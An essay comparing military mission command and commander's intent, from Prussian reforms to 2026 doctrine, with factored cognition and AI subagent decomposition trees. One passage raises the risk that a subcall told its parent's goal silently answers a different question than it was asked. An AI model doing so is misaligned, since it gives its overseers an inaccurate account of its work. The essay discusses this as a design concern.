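# Commander's intent and mission command: passing purpose down a hierarchy of orders or subtasks

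## Orders, subtasks and the purpose behind them

Mission command is a method of military command in which superiors state what they want achieved and why, and leave most of the how to subordinates. Armies developed it over about two centuries, starting in Prussia. Factored cognition is a method of solving a hard problem by combining many small, mostly independent pieces of reasoning from workers (people or AI models) who may not know the whole problem. It is a research idea from the late 2010s, developed by people who wanted to get careful reasoning out of machine learning. Both methods divide work that is too big for one person and pass the pieces down a hierarchy, but they differ on how much the workers at the bottom should know.

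### An order with its reason attached

People usually carry out an order later, in a place its writer cannot see. ADP 6-0, the U.S. Army's command manual of July 2019, assumes that the situation will have changed by then. The enemy may do something unexpected, a road may be impassable, or units may use supplies at a rate nobody planned for. No one person knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could keep up with the number of decisions. Subordinate leaders often have a better view of what is happening, so the Army concludes that they should make much of the decisions themselves. It defines mission command as the approach that "empowers subordinate decision making and decentralized execution appropriate to the situation".

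Subordinates who are free to decide how to act also need to know why they are acting. A platoon leader who doesn't know the purpose of the battalion's attack can only guess, and the platoon leader across the valley may guess something else. A shared purpose keeps their decisions consistent. The U.S. Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* divides every mission into a task, which is the action to take, and an intent, which is the reason for taking it. A commander can often state both in one sentence using "in order to", as in the manual's example, "Control the bridge in order to prevent the enemy from escaping across the river."

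Without the eleven words after "bridge," that sentence would order only an action. Suppose the platoon reaches the bridge and finds the enemy wading across a ford half a mile upstream. Under the shortened order, the platoon leader has succeeded by taking the bridge, even though the enemy gets away. A platoon leader with the full order can see that the bridge no longer matters, and can go for the ford or at least report it by radio. Or suppose the enemy is not leaving, and fresh enemy troops are approaching the bridge from the far bank. Then the commander has misread the situation, and a platoon leader who knows the order was meant to stop an escape can say so.

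The U.S. Marine Corps ranks the intent above the task because a change in the situation can make the task obsolete, while the reason behind it tends to last longer. The commander may still change that reason later. The Marines also expect a subordinate commander who gets a mission without a clear purpose to ask for one.

A bare list of actions can be useful when several units have to reach the same obstacle in the right order. Each unit needs to know what the others will do, and a subordinate who improvises can endanger everyone else. The U.S. Army accepts tighter central control for such operations, including air assaults and river crossings. Even then, subordinates must use their initiative to achieve what the commander wants when "existing orders no longer make sense in the context of execution".

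### A question in pieces

The easiest introduction to factored cognition is a thought experiment in *Factored Cognition*, a project description by Ought, a non-profit that looks for ways to use machine learning for deliberation. A person has a computer and 15 minutes to answer a question. They can look up facts, do calculations and weigh a few considerations, which is enough to answer many questions. They could not answer others, such as Ought's example of what a field theory looks like in which supersymmetry is spontaneously broken. Someone new to this part of physics would probably spend all 15 minutes on the vocabulary.

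In what Ought calls a one-step amplification, the person can delegate up to 100 tasks during those 15 minutes to assistants who are equally capable and motivated copies of the same person. Each assistant also has 15 minutes by its own clock, but runs so fast that the answer arrives the moment the person hands over the task. The 100 assistants can then each be given 100 assistants, and each of those another 100.

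One layer of assistants does about 25 hours of thinking in total. Two layers do about 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, and three layers do about 250,000 hours, or some 125 working years. Yet nobody in the arrangement has thought about anything for longer than 15 minutes. The project's main open question is which tasks, if any, would stay out of reach under this limit. Ought raised the question and did not claim to know the answer.

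In a 2018 talk, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought explained how to set this up with real people. A worker gets a workspace containing a question and can write notes, reply, or ask sub-questions. Every sub-question goes to a different worker, who gets a new workspace and the same options. Each workspace has a budget, which the worker divides among the sub-questions so that the process can't grow without limit.

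The question at the top is the root question. One worker splits it into subtasks and other workers split those again, forming a decomposition tree. A subcall is one worker or model call with one subtask, and its parent is the call that set the subtask. A call in the middle of the tree is both a subcall and a parent, much as a company commander takes orders from a battalion commander and gives them to platoon leaders.

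Stuhlmüller's simplest case is arithmetic. To multiply 347 by 68, the root call can assign 347 times 60 to one subcall and 347 times 8 to another, then add the results. Telling the second subcall that the larger problem involves 68 would not help it. His hardest cases are problems from halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader normally reaches such a problem after many easier ones, with concepts and habits that took weeks to build, and Stuhlmüller said it was not entirely clear to him how a crowd of workers with 15 minutes each could replace them.

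The scheme differs from an ordinary division of labour in how little each worker sees. Under a rule called bounded context, each worker sees only a small, fixed amount of information, normally its own question and the answers to any sub-questions it has asked, and cannot see the other workspaces. Stuhlmüller allowed pointers, which are references to things too big to write out, so that a worker can ask why the protagonist of a novel crashed the car without pasting in the novel. Pointers let the tree as a whole handle large objects, but they give workers no information about the tree's purpose. He expected that workers would often apply some operation to every item on a list without knowing or caring what the operation or the items were.

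Ought described its aim as solving difficult problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions", each from a worker who cannot see the big picture. It wants the steps small and explicit so that a machine can learn to imitate them and a person can supervise them. In a 2022 tutorial, Ought similarly wrote of "mostly independent tasks". Both phrases include "mostly", so neither rules out telling a worker a little about the context.

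Developers now routinely build software with trees of this kind, at least shallow ones. Anthropic lets its Claude models hand part of a job to a subagent, a second model call with its own instructions. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window (the text a model can process at one time) and none of the parent's conversation. The only content passed down is the prompt the parent writes, so Anthropic advises including any file paths, error messages or decisions that the job depends on. This rule is looser than Ought's, because it limits what a subagent inherits but not the length of the prompt. As with Ought's rule, though, if the parent does not write down why the work is needed, the subagent has to infer the reason from the rest of the prompt or work without it.

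### Self-contained and ill-posed subtasks

People at Ought call a subtask self-contained when a worker can solve it without knowing the wider task it serves. If the root question is a hard physics problem, someone should be able to solve a self-contained piece of it without even knowing that physics is involved. They also said that most real collaboration does not work this way, since everyone on the team knows the overall task. An engineer who designs the steering for an electric car may know very little about batteries, but knows that the steering is for a car.

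That remark implies that factored cognition requires something people rarely do, so the success of ordinary teams is weak evidence that it will work. It also implies that ordinary teams have a safeguard that a decomposition tree lacks, because the steering engineer will notice if the specification describes a boat.

Such an engineer would catch an ill-posed subtask, one whose faithful completion would not serve the parent's goal. For example, the parent's task is to find out which of two trains reaches Leeds first, but it assigns a subcall to find out which one departs first.

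The question itself is clear, answerable and self-contained. The subcall checks the timetable and correctly reports that the 9:05 departs before the 9:20. The parent then assumes the 9:05 is the faster choice, but it is a stopping service that the 9:20 overtakes. Anyone who checked the subcall's work against its instructions would pass it. The fault is that the subtask doesn't fit the goal, and a worker who sees only the subtask has no way to check that. A shrewd worker might guess that arrival times matter too, because people who ask about departure times often care about both, but some just want to know when to leave the house.

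A purpose statement is a sentence or two explaining what the parent wants the answer for. The subcall already has the timetable open, so if it is also told that the parent wants the earliest arrival, it can recognize that it was asked the wrong question, as in the example of the bridge and the ford.

The order to control the bridge may have been a good one until events overtook it, whereas the timetable has not changed and the parent split its question badly before looking at the facts. In both cases, though, the subordinate or subcall has found out something that the commander or parent did not know, and the military argument for stating purposes relies heavily on that. This will be true in only some parts of a decomposition tree, so even on a favourable view the benefit should be uneven. A subcall that reads a timetable or searches a large program may well find things its parent never saw,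 but one that multiplies 347 by 8 will not, and doesn't need a purpose statement.

### Telling workers what bounded context withholds

Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates the purpose behind their orders, which workers with bounded context don't see. A Marine who has no clear purpose is supposed to go back up the chain of command and ask. In the basic workspace that Stuhlmüller of Ought described, a worker can reply, take notes or ask questions of those below, but cannot ask the parent a question. He mentioned clarifying questions only as a possible addition in another version of the system.

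A decomposition tree might be able to keep each worker's view narrow, so that each step stays small enough to record and supervise, and still give each worker enough of the parent's goal to recognise a subtask that has gone wrong. If eleven words are enough in the bridge example, it seems a purpose statement need not take up much of even a very small context.

A purpose statement adds few words, but word count may be the wrong measure of its drawbacks. The statement gives the subcall part of the big picture, which Ought set out to do without, and a second goal besides answering the question. When the platoon leader abandons the bridge for the ford, the commander still gets the intended result and will sooner or later hear about the change on the radio. A subcall given the goal might usefully report that the question looks wrong, but it might also substitute a question that seems to fit the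 goal better, without saying so. If the parent asked which train departs first and the reply is "the 9:20", the parent has no way to detect that the subcall answered a different question.

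## How Prussian practice became modern mission-command doctrine

On 14 October 1806 Napoleon defeated the Prussian army at Jena. *Initiative Within the Philosophy of Auftragstaktik* (Sonnenberger, 2015) quotes the historian Robert Citino's account of the battle. Ney, one of Napoleon's marshals, reached the field and pushed his troops into the line between two other French corps without waiting for orders. A Prussian infantry division halted within range of the French skirmishers and formed line as if on a parade ground. Ney's initiative was a mixed success, because his leading units got ahead of their neighbours, who had to fight forward to relieve him. But the Prussians lost so badly that their army had to change.

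Part of the trouble was the size of armies. Frederick the Great could direct a battle from a hilltop, but the mass armies that followed the French Revolution were too big for that. They had to march in separate bodies because the roads could not carry everyone and the troops took their food from the surrounding country. A commander could not direct divisions hour by hour when they were a day's march apart.

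After Jena, reformers led by Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau built a corps of trained staff officers and wanted them to be eager to act independently. The U.S. Army traces mission command to these reforms. In *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, however, the historian David Stahel draws on German research by Stephan Leistenschneider and treats the reforms as only a starting point, dating the practice itself from 1858, half a century later.

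### Shorter orders

In December 1858 Prussia's regent, Prince William, complained in an order about peacetime training that superiors stepped in too early. He said their subordinates never learned to act alone and stopped enjoying the service, while the superiors kept doing their previous jobs when they should have been preparing for higher ones. He told his generals to end the practice.

In the same year, Helmuth von Moltke, the new head of the Prussian general staff, watched its annual war games and objected to how much paper officers used for orders. The historian Jörg Muth tells the story in The Strategy Bridge's *The Language of Mission Command and the Necessity of an Historical Approach*. Moltke's rule was that an order should contain only what the subordinate cannot work out for himself in pursuing his goals. Muth thinks nobody has defined mission command better since.

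Moltke also argued that a senior commander who keeps intervening does other people's jobs and takes on more tasks than he can complete, a warning the U.S. Army still quotes. He also believed that no plan could extend with certainty beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, so most of the detail in a long order would be wasted.

His rule covers what to leave out of an order. Read strictly, it also requires commanders to include the reason, because a subordinate can usually work out how to cross a river but not why his superior wants him across. German officers did not always include it. *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy in the Twenty-First Century* (Rosseels, 2012) begins with an order that Colonel Kurt Zeitzler, chief of staff of a German armoured group, gave on 13 May 1940. The divisions were to cross the German border, the Belgian border and the River Meuse, and Zeitzler did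 not care how.

That order gives much freedom but no purpose. The officers in the room may have already known the plan. If they did not, they were in no better position than the platoon leader who is told only to control the bridge.

### The regulations of 1888

Breech-loading rifles made the problem worse. *Auftragstaktik* (Nelsen, 1987) describes how enemy fire in the wars of 1866 and 1870–71 forced Prussian units to spread out until senior commanders could not see them properly or control them. Captains and lieutenants had to make decisions that their superiors used to make. Nelsen writes that the results were often disastrous because nobody had trained these junior officers for it.

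Stahel judges the junior officers more favorably. He reports that their initiative made up for mistakes higher up more than a few times. Some senior commanders still suppressed this initiative, and others had to plead for it. General August von Goeben was still telling his subordinate generals to "Act independently!" on the eve of the battle of Gravelotte in August 1870.

Prussian and German officers argued about the remedy for some thirty years. Opponents of the new method, whom historians call the normal-tacticians, wanted standard procedures binding on everyone. An infantry attack depended on bringing men and firepower together at one place and time, and they couldn't see how that would work if each junior commander made his own arrangements. One of them argued that even excellent leaders would achieve little with troops who had not drilled in set formations. They also feared that discipline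 would suffer. Stahel thinks both worries were reasonable, and the one about discipline proved right in the Second World War, when senior German officers pursued their own preferred operations and claimed to be following orders "to destroy the enemy".

The army decided against the normal-tacticians in its 1888 infantry drill regulations. Commanders were to tell subordinates in general terms what to do and let them decide how. According to Nelsen, the aim was to produce leaders who were used to making tactical judgments and less likely to freeze when no instructions came. The argument continued until German officers had studied the Boer War and the Russo-Japanese War, after which the army confirmed the principle in its 1906 drill regulations. Even General Sigismund von Schlichting, a leading advocate, warned against treating independence as an absolute law, since some situations require closer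 control.

By then, American officers had also made distance a reason to state the purpose of an order. In its Field Service Regulations of 1905, the U.S. Army told commanders to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive, or when they could not foresee the circumstances in which subordinates would carry it out. In such cases the commander should "lay stress upon the object to be attained, and leave open the means".

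### Truppenführung and the radio

Nelsen writes that German officers used the method freely in the opening campaigns of the First World War, then less as trained leaders died and trench warfare encouraged detailed orders. He thinks it revived from 1916, when the army adopted looser defences and new assault tactics in which even sergeants had to act without orders. Stahel cites a more recent study by Tony Cowan, which suggests that trench warfare weakened the practice from 1917 onward. The two accounts are hard to reconcile unless training behind the lines and command at the front developed differently.

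The army issued its best-known manual, *Truppenführung* ("troop leadership"), in 1933. By then its main concern was speed, because Germany had potential enemies on both sides and expected to win only by beating one before the other was ready. The manual's first article describes leadership in war as an art and "a free creative activity". Officers were to put clarity above correct form in their orders, and to avoid orders so detailed that they slowed an attack. The manual also repeats Moltke's rule of 1858. The army taught that doing nothing was worse than making an honest mistake, and in exceptional cases a subordinate could abandon a task if he still served the commander's intent.

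Orders were brief and usually oral. Nelsen explains that this was possible because commanders and subordinates spent long hours together on map exercises and terrain walks, discussing tactical problems until each knew how the other thought. A subordinate therefore understood some of the purpose before he received the order, and could infer what a short statement of intent left unsaid.

Between the wars, German officers debated in their journals whether subordinates still needed so much independence now that a superior could reach them by radio at any moment. The historian Marco Sigg, whose findings Stahel summarises, studied three German divisions of the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. Better communications and the habit of leading from the front let commanders direct their subordinates very closely. A German training document of 1944 put departures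 from orders at 5 per cent. Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front in 1942 and 1943, so they may not be typical of an army on the attack. At higher levels, he found ambitious generals who went well beyond their orders and sometimes contradicted the intent behind them.

Sigg's finding suggests that the case for mission command weakens as communication improves, which complicates the comparison with factored cognition. A subcall can return its answer to its parent in moments, without enemy interference. Distance forced Prussian commanders to leave details to subordinates, whereas a designer chooses to limit a subcall's context and could relax that limit.

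### A disputed word

Sources disagree about when the word *Auftragstaktik* came into use. Nelsen wrote in 1987 that it came into general use only after the Second World War, when former German generals coined it to describe how their army had operated. He called it an "artificial, after-the-fact construct" without a precise definition. Stahel reports that it was already appearing in German military publications in the 1890s, alongside competing terms such as *Auftragsverfahren* (task system). Sonnenberger finds it in use from 1906.

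The generals therefore cannot have coined the term. Nelsen's other claim may still hold, because specialists can use a word in their debates for decades before most people do. His caution certainly holds, since anyone who writes about Auftragstaktik in the war of 1870 is applying a later label to a practice that was uneven at the time.

Later armies tended to interpret Prussian practice to suit their own needs. In Sigg's view, the West German army valued it mainly because it suited the ideal of the soldier as a "citizen in uniform", an idea that would have meant little to the German army of 1940. War on the Rocks' *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command* (2025) recounts that American generals William DePuy and Donn Starry looked to the example of German troops who had fought outnumbered on the Eastern Front. Other American officers have since preferred the examples of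 the German capture of the Belgian fort of Eben-Emael in 1940 or the U.S. armoured raids into Baghdad in 2003.

*Command for the Mission*, an Australian Army Research Centre paper, argues that its author's fellow officers have romanticised a small part of German history. The commanders they admire often interfered with their subordinates. Erwin Rommel thought it a mistake to assume that every officer would make the most of his situation, and he went forward to take charge when he saw fit. Heinz Guderian spent the first four days of the invasion of the Soviet Union with the commander of his leading division. The paper recommends that a superior vary his control with the importance of the task and the maturity of the subordinate, and explain why he has chosen to give orders that way.

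Stahel concludes that there was never a golden age of Auftragstaktik. If he and Sigg are right, German battlefield success is rather weak evidence for modern mission command, because the army that won those battles often did not practice it.

### Adoption by NATO armies

The U.S. Army emphasised mission orders in the 1982 and 1986 editions of its main operations manual, Field Manual 100-5, and many officers linked this to the German practice. Nelsen thought the Army had adopted only a small part of that practice. He wanted the Army to adopt the training, the long contact between superior and subordinate, and the tolerance of honest mistakes as well.

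He argued for adopting the rest because, in the next war, units would be further apart, events would move faster, and electronic warfare would often cut the radio. He pointed to the Army's National Training Center, where the enemy's attack usually overwhelmed battalion commanders who tried to control even part of their force in detail. The center's former commander, Major General E. S. Leland, warned that a unit that did well only at what its boss checked would struggle.

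The Marine Corps came to similar ideas through manoeuvre warfare, an approach to defeating an enemy by acting faster than he can respond. William Lind's *Maneuver Warfare Handbook* made mission-type orders a central part of this approach. The Marines set out their own version of these ideas in *Warfighting*, first published in 1989.

British doctrine also dates from 1989 and owed much to American thinking, but it met a cool reception. According to an article from the Australian Army Research Centre, British corps commanders in Germany in the 1970s and 1980s had spent years preparing detailed plans against a Soviet attack, and they certainly did not want battalion commanders showing initiative and rushing about as if they knew better. Their view is understandable, since a prepared defence needs the same close coordination as a river crossing. Mission command had a "difficult birth" in the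 British Army of the 1990s.

NATO has since made mission command a core principle of its capstone doctrine, AJP-01, which bases it on trust and mutual understanding. The U.S. Army's ADP 6-0 implements a NATO standardisation agreement on the command of allied land forces.

### The doctrine in force in 2026

The U.S. Army replaced the phrase "command and control" with "mission command" in the first change to its 2008 operations manual, to put people ahead of technology, as Roosevelt reported for Defense Daily. In 2012 General Martin Dempsey, then the most senior U.S. officer, published a white paper on mission command that War on the Rocks credits with setting off a wave of new doctrine. The Army issued the first ADP 6-0 that May.

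Soldiers then used "mission command" to mean a philosophy, a staff function and the computer systems that supported it. The 2019 edition was meant to clear up this confusion. *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* (Stenson and Crisco, 2019) explains that the Army brought back "command and control" as the general term, which also matched its allies' usage, and kept "mission command" for its preferred approach.

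The Army changed its definition of mission command more than its announcement might suggest. In 2012 it defined mission command as the exercise of authority by a commander who uses mission orders "to enable disciplined initiative within the commander's intent". In 2019 it dropped that phrase and added "appropriate to the situation", which leaves more room for close control. The Army also revised its list of principles, which now begins with competence, absent from the earlier six. Both changes move American doctrine a little towards the Australian officer's view that the commander should judge how much freedom a subordinate can use.

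The 2019 manual remains the Army's principal publication on command, as Major C. Wayne Culbreth notes in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, but the Army has been adding guidance around it. In May 2026 it promoted a doctrine note on replacing large headquarters with networks of small, dispersed ones. DVIDS's *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (2026) presents this change as a response to constant surveillance and long-range precision weapons. A 46-page guide, "How the Army Fights", followed in the autumn. Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026) describes it as a shift from two decades of small-unit counterinsurgency to manoeuvre by divisions and brigades. An army that disperses its headquarters and expects attacks on its communications faces some of the same problems Moltke did.

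Britain publishes AJP-01 with national additions, and the British Army has kept mission command as a central tenet. One of its newer guiding principles gives subordinates an absolute responsibility to act to achieve their superior's intent. A serving British officer who signs himself Tom objects in the online journal Wavell Room that this puts the emphasis in the wrong place. He thinks the responsibility lies with commanders, because they must delegate decisions and give subordinates the means to make them. His objection seems fair, since subordinates can't use authority that their superior has kept.

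### Whether officers practise it

In January 2019 General Stephen Townsend, who ran the U.S. Army's training and doctrine command, told reporters that he had been asking classes at Army leadership schools who believed in the tenets of mission command. He found it "shocking to see how few hands go up", according to Military Times' *The past decade of war has eroded the decision-making confidence* (2019).

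Townsend's show of hands is poor evidence because he asked about belief rather than practice, and people may have many reasons to keep their hands down in front of a general. His explanation is more useful. He had plenty of latitude in Afghanistan in 2002 and in Iraq in 2006, but later deployments centred on advising local forces, and a young officer who wanted to drive a few kilometres to visit a partner unit needed a stack of documents and a brigadier general's permission. He thought that after ten years of this, officers had lost confidence in making hard choices themselves.

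Research on other armies has produced broadly similar findings. Niklas Nilsson's 2020 study of Swedish company commanders found little tolerance for failure, along with administrative demands that fitted badly with mission command. In a 2025 study of senior NATO officers, Søren Sjøgren and Nilsson found that commanders interpreted the written doctrine differently from one another and that exercises tended to reward compliance over taking risks and building trust. Officers who never practise departing from a plan in training are unlikely to do it well in battle.

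Muth goes further in The Strategy Bridge, claiming that American mission command exists "only on paper". He blames the way the U.S. Army selects and educates its officers. He also criticizes its manuals, contrasting them with German ones whose sentences rarely ran past sixteen words. He was writing before the 2019 revision, and he describes the German army much more favorably than Sigg does. Vego, in *Bureaucratization Of US Military Decisionmaking Process*, blames the planning process. He writes that staffs prepare a briefing for almost every step, and that the commander's intent is so long that it resembles a list of tasks. Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer, would cut the staffs and rely on short orders and delegation once the initial plan is issued.

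None of these remedies would remove the temptation that came with radio, and drones have made it much stronger. In the Modern War Institute article, Culbreth describes a brigade headquarters that can watch a company's drone video live and type instructions straight to a platoon leader's device. The video makes senior officers feel present at the fight. But the brigade commander has a staff of 150 to interpret the pictures, while the company commander, without that help, may be looking at the same map on a tablet in a basement under artillery fire.

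One objection is that closer control may now be the right choice. If the colonel can see what the captain sees, distance is a much weaker reason to leave decisions to the captain, as some German officers suspected in the 1930s. Townsend answers that the link will fail or, worse, that the enemy will feed it false positions. He wants subordinates who are "smart enough to realize the plan I gave you will not work" and can make a better one without talking to him.

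Culbreth's answer would apply even if the link never failed, because somebody would still have to decide which incoming reports matter. He proposes using the commander's intent to decide. Software would hide video from a neighbouring sector as long as it had no bearing on the company's current tasks, and raise an alert if, say, enemy armour appeared there. This is so far only a design idea, but it suggests that a stated purpose can reduce how much a worker has to look at, which is relevant to anyone trying to keep a worker's context small.

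## What an order says besides the task

A brigade is withdrawing west across a river, with the enemy a few hours behind. One of its battalions has to keep the crossing safe, and the battalion commander gives the road bridge to B Company. The shortest order he could write has eight words:

> B Company holds the road bridge until 18:00.

Adding the purpose makes it 17:

> B Company holds the road bridge until 18:00 in order to let the brigade withdraw across it.

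Adding limits, resources and the intent of the commander two levels up makes it 69:

> B Company holds the road bridge until 18:00 in order to let the brigade withdraw across it. Stay within a kilometre of the bridge, and do not demolish it without battalion's permission. You have an engineer section and first call on the battalion's mortars. The brigade commander intends to bring the whole brigade west of the river tonight, fit to stop the enemy on the west bank at dawn.

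The order is still only sixty-nine words long, partly because the company already knows how to defend a bridge. The U.S. Army's *ADP 6-0* (2019) tells commanders never to repeat standing procedures, or anything else the force commonly understands, in a mission order. They should tell each subordinate unit the who, what, when, where and why of its task, and particularly emphasize the why.

### What the company could not work out for itself

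If the battalion commander gave only the purpose, that the brigade had to get across, all three companies might go to the bridge and leave a ford upstream unguarded. Good judgement at the bridge would not help, because the right place for B Company depends on what the other two are doing.

If the order left out the purpose, the company commander could not tell what the bridge was for. He might be there to stop the enemy crossing, to keep the road open for friendly troops, or to save the bridge for a counter-attack next week. If he assumed he was there to stop the enemy, he might blow up the bridge at 15:00 and strand the brigade on the wrong bank. The purpose also explains the time. Someone has estimated that the last vehicle will be over by 18:00, and that estimate could be wrong.

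The end state is the set of conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation ends. In the bridge order, it is a brigade west of the river and fit to fight at dawn. A company commander who knew the purpose but not the end state would not know what losses to accept in his own company. The brigade commander expects to fight again in the morning and will want B Company with him. If no fighting were expected after the crossing, it might make sense to lose B Company to save everyone else.

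Commander's intent covers the purpose and end state of the whole operation, whereas an "in order to" clause gives the reason for one unit's task. The U.S. Army wants a commander's intent to explain the broader purpose in relation to what his own superior is trying to do, rather than repeat the reason in his mission statement. Field Marshal Slim, whom the Army's manual quotes, left his operation orders to better draftsmen but always wrote the intention himself. He called it "usually the shortest of all paragraphs" and always the most important.

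Constraints are limits on what a subordinate may do. He can infer some of them from the purpose. If he knows that the brigade needs the bridge, he doesn't need an order not to destroy it at noon. But he cannot see whether a battalion is still straggling in from the east, so the battalion commander keeps the decision about demolition. The one-kilometre limit would be even harder to infer. The brigade's artillery may plan to shell the ground beyond it, for example, and could hit the company there. The British Army's *Army Doctrine Publication Land Operations* gives subordinates freedom "within specified and implied constraints", so they must work out the implied ones themselves.

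The British list of resources includes time, information, space and the rules of engagement as well as men and equipment. A company commander who does not know that he has first call on the mortars may give up ground he could have held. It would be worse if he assumed he had first call when another company did.

### Five armies' worth of definitions

Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence* begins with definitions of intent that he collected from American combat officers at two Army schools. The officers disagreed about how many elements intent should have (one said two, another five) and about whether the process should be structured or informal. The manuals do not fully agree either.

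The U.S. Army takes its definition of intent from American joint doctrine, in which intent expresses "the purpose of the operation and the desired military end state". In the U.S. Marine Corps, a mission consists of a task and the reason for it, and intent is only the reason. *The Cmdr's Intent*, a page from a Marine Corps University planning course, calls it the commander's "personal expression of the purpose of the operation". The British Army's 2017 field manual on command, quoted in Wavell Room's *Intent Statements* (2021), defines intent as "a statement of the outcome that the Commander wishes to accomplish".

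The Marines define intent as a reason, the British Army as a result, and the U.S. Army as both. In the bridge example this makes little difference, because "to let the brigade withdraw" and "the brigade is west of the river" mean nearly the same thing. The difference matters when one result could serve several reasons. The brigade might be crossing to defend the far bank or to go home, and a subordinate given only the result would not know which. Conversely, a company told only to protect a withdrawal may not know when it has finished. The U.S. Army's definition seems the best of the three for a subordinate who has to manage alone, though it requires a longer statement.

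British usage is not quite settled. The Army withdrew its edition of *Land Operations* in May 2022. The Centre for Army Leadership, citing the replacement, describes leaders who grant freedom of action "with a reason why and within a clear intent", which treats the reason as separate from the intent.

German officers use the word *Absicht*, meaning "intent" or "intention". In a 2002 *Military Review* article explaining German doctrine to American readers, Major General Werner Widder wrote that a leader must make his intention known, set clear and achievable objectives, and provide the forces and means to reach them.

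In *Initiative and Intent*, a 1997 monograph, U.S. Army Major Ryan uses "intent" for the broad aim of an operation and "intentions" for the plan to achieve it. He complains that American commanders and manual writers have used the two words interchangeably since 1905, and blames this for the continuing confusion over what an intent statement should contain. Several of the arguments below seem to be between people who want the statement to give an aim and people who want it to give a plan.

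NATO's planning manual, *AJP-5*, has a separate heading for commander's intent, but the British Army noted in *Land Operations* that NATO had no formally agreed definition even of mission command. It warned that nations might interpret and apply it differently.

### Whether to include the method

An older American formula for intent was purpose, method and end state. The U.S. Army dropped the method from the formula in its 1997 staff manual, FM 101-5. According to *Military Decision Making Process*, a briefing on the changes, it did so because the order already includes the method in the concept of operations, the paragraph where the commander describes how the parts of his force will work together. The later formula was end state, key tasks and an optional expanded purpose. The Center for Army Lessons Learned found that both formulas had many defenders and opponents. It thought intent should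 be judged by whether subordinates one and two levels down knew roughly what the force had to accomplish, and why, and could picture the battlefield at the end.

People who want the method left out worry that it will overshadow the rest of the intent statement. Shattuck reproduces a statement of more than 200 words by an American brigade commander at the National Training Center. The commander says in the first sentence that the purpose is to protect the corps's rear and the build-up of friendly forces, but he spends most of the rest assigning hills, corridors and phase lines to particular units. Shattuck objects that a subordinate who fails at any one of the listed tasks has failed to achieve the commander's intent, even if the corps's rear is safe.

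Later in the same exercise, a battalion commander asked what his unit was really supposed to do. The brigade commander, somewhat frustrated, told him to take care of one thing, because otherwise another task force would not be able to get through. Shattuck thinks this was arguably a clearer statement of intent than the written one. That seems right, because it gave the battalion commander a priority and a reason for it.

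Subordinates who are given freedom may get in each other's way. Shattuck cites General Moshe Dayan, who commanded the Israeli army in the 1956 Sinai campaign. Dayan described telling a unit to reach the Suez Canal within 48 hours along a given axis of advance, and not to signal for more men or vehicles because there were none. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that without a strong controlling hand, "our capacity for misadventure [was] limitless".

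This is weaker evidence for including the method than it first appears, because Dayan's order, as quoted, has a task, a deadline and a limit on resources, but no stated purpose. A brigade that knew what the other two were fighting for might have joined in, but it might have done so on the wrong side of the hill, and only a shared plan would have prevented that.

The U.S. Army defines key tasks as the significant activities that the whole force must perform to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground. They are not assigned to particular units, and the commander is supposed to give a purpose for each. At the bridge, the brigade commander might list keeping the road west of the river clear of broken-down vehicles as a key task. No single company is responsible for it, but any of them might need to know about it.

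Angus Fletcher, a professor of story science, and Lieutenant Colonel Tom Gaines, who studied American special operations teams together, recommend cutting the intent further in an article for the Modern War Institute. They want two sentences that give one critical action and the reason for it. Their main worry is competing priorities. A commander who says "Take that hill, and don't lose any soldiers" has given two orders and left the subordinate to choose between them and take the blame. They want the commander to rank the two before speaking. This seems right, although ranking more than two priorities can take more than a sentence.

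In the format prescribed in Britain, the commander states the purpose, lists the objectives and effects grouped by time or space, and then summarises what success looks like and what comes next. Captain Andy Wiltshire, the engineer officer who wrote the Wavell Room article, says that in practice readers get a "to-do list" in capital letters and abbreviations. He would keep the list of objectives and effects because it is useful at some levels of command, but he wants the opening written in language that a lance corporal can understand.

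His own example shows how difficult this is. In it, a brigade must seize three river crossings in York. The opening paragraph covers speed, darkness and the commander's preferred style, including his view of boldness. Only the last sentence explains that other friendly forces will pass through the brigade to continue the attack, which is presumably why the crossings matter. A lance corporal who read only the first paragraph would not learn this purpose.

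The case for leaving the method out of the intent is strong if the subordinate has the whole order in front of him, since he can find the method a few paragraphs later. The case is weaker if the intent is the only part he will remember. The current American manual leaves the format to the commander, with the advice that anything longer than a brief paragraph is probably too long. Commanders have not always been that brief. Shattuck cites the psychologist Gary Klein's analysis of 97 intent statements, which ranged from 21 to 484 words.

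Marine Corps University reasonably attributes some of this variation to how long the commander has worked with his subordinates and staff, and to how much operational experience they have between them. A captain who has served under the same colonel for two years can manage with a sentence. A subcall that starts with a fresh context has no history with its parent, so by this standard it needs more explanation than the captain.

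### The intent two levels up

A company commander who is told why his battalion wants the bridge might reasonably ask why the brigade wants the battalion there, and so on up to the head of government. Armies usually stop at two levels. For the bridge, the relevant part of the hierarchy looks like this:

- Brigade commander's intent: bring the whole brigade west of the river tonight, fit to stop the enemy at dawn.
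  - Battalion commander's intent: keep the crossing open until the rest of the brigade is over.
    - B Company's task: hold the road bridge until 18:00.

B Company's commander has to remember all three lines. A platoon leader under him has to remember his own task and the intents of the company and battalion commanders, but not the brigade commander's intent about dawn on the west bank. The battalion commander has to remember his own task and the intents of the brigade and division commanders, though B Company doesn't need the division commander's. Each of them has three things to remember, and would still have three if the army added five more levels at the top. Without this limit, the person at the bottom of a ten-level hierarchy would have to remember his own task and nine intents.

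Knowing the intent of commanders at two levels also lets a subordinate notice when the two are inconsistent. Without the brigade commander's intent, B Company's commander would have to take the battalion commander's on trust.

In Fletcher and Gaines's example, each order gives one action and one reason. A commander has to take a hill in order to cover a unit below it. He tells a team leader to fire on the hill so that other teams can capture it, and she tells a soldier to keep the machine guns supplied so that the gunners can keep firing. The orders are admirably simple, but neither the team leader nor the soldier has heard of the unit below the hill. If that unit moves away, they will go on helping to capture a hill that nobody needs. Under the two-levels rule, at least the team leader would know about the unit.

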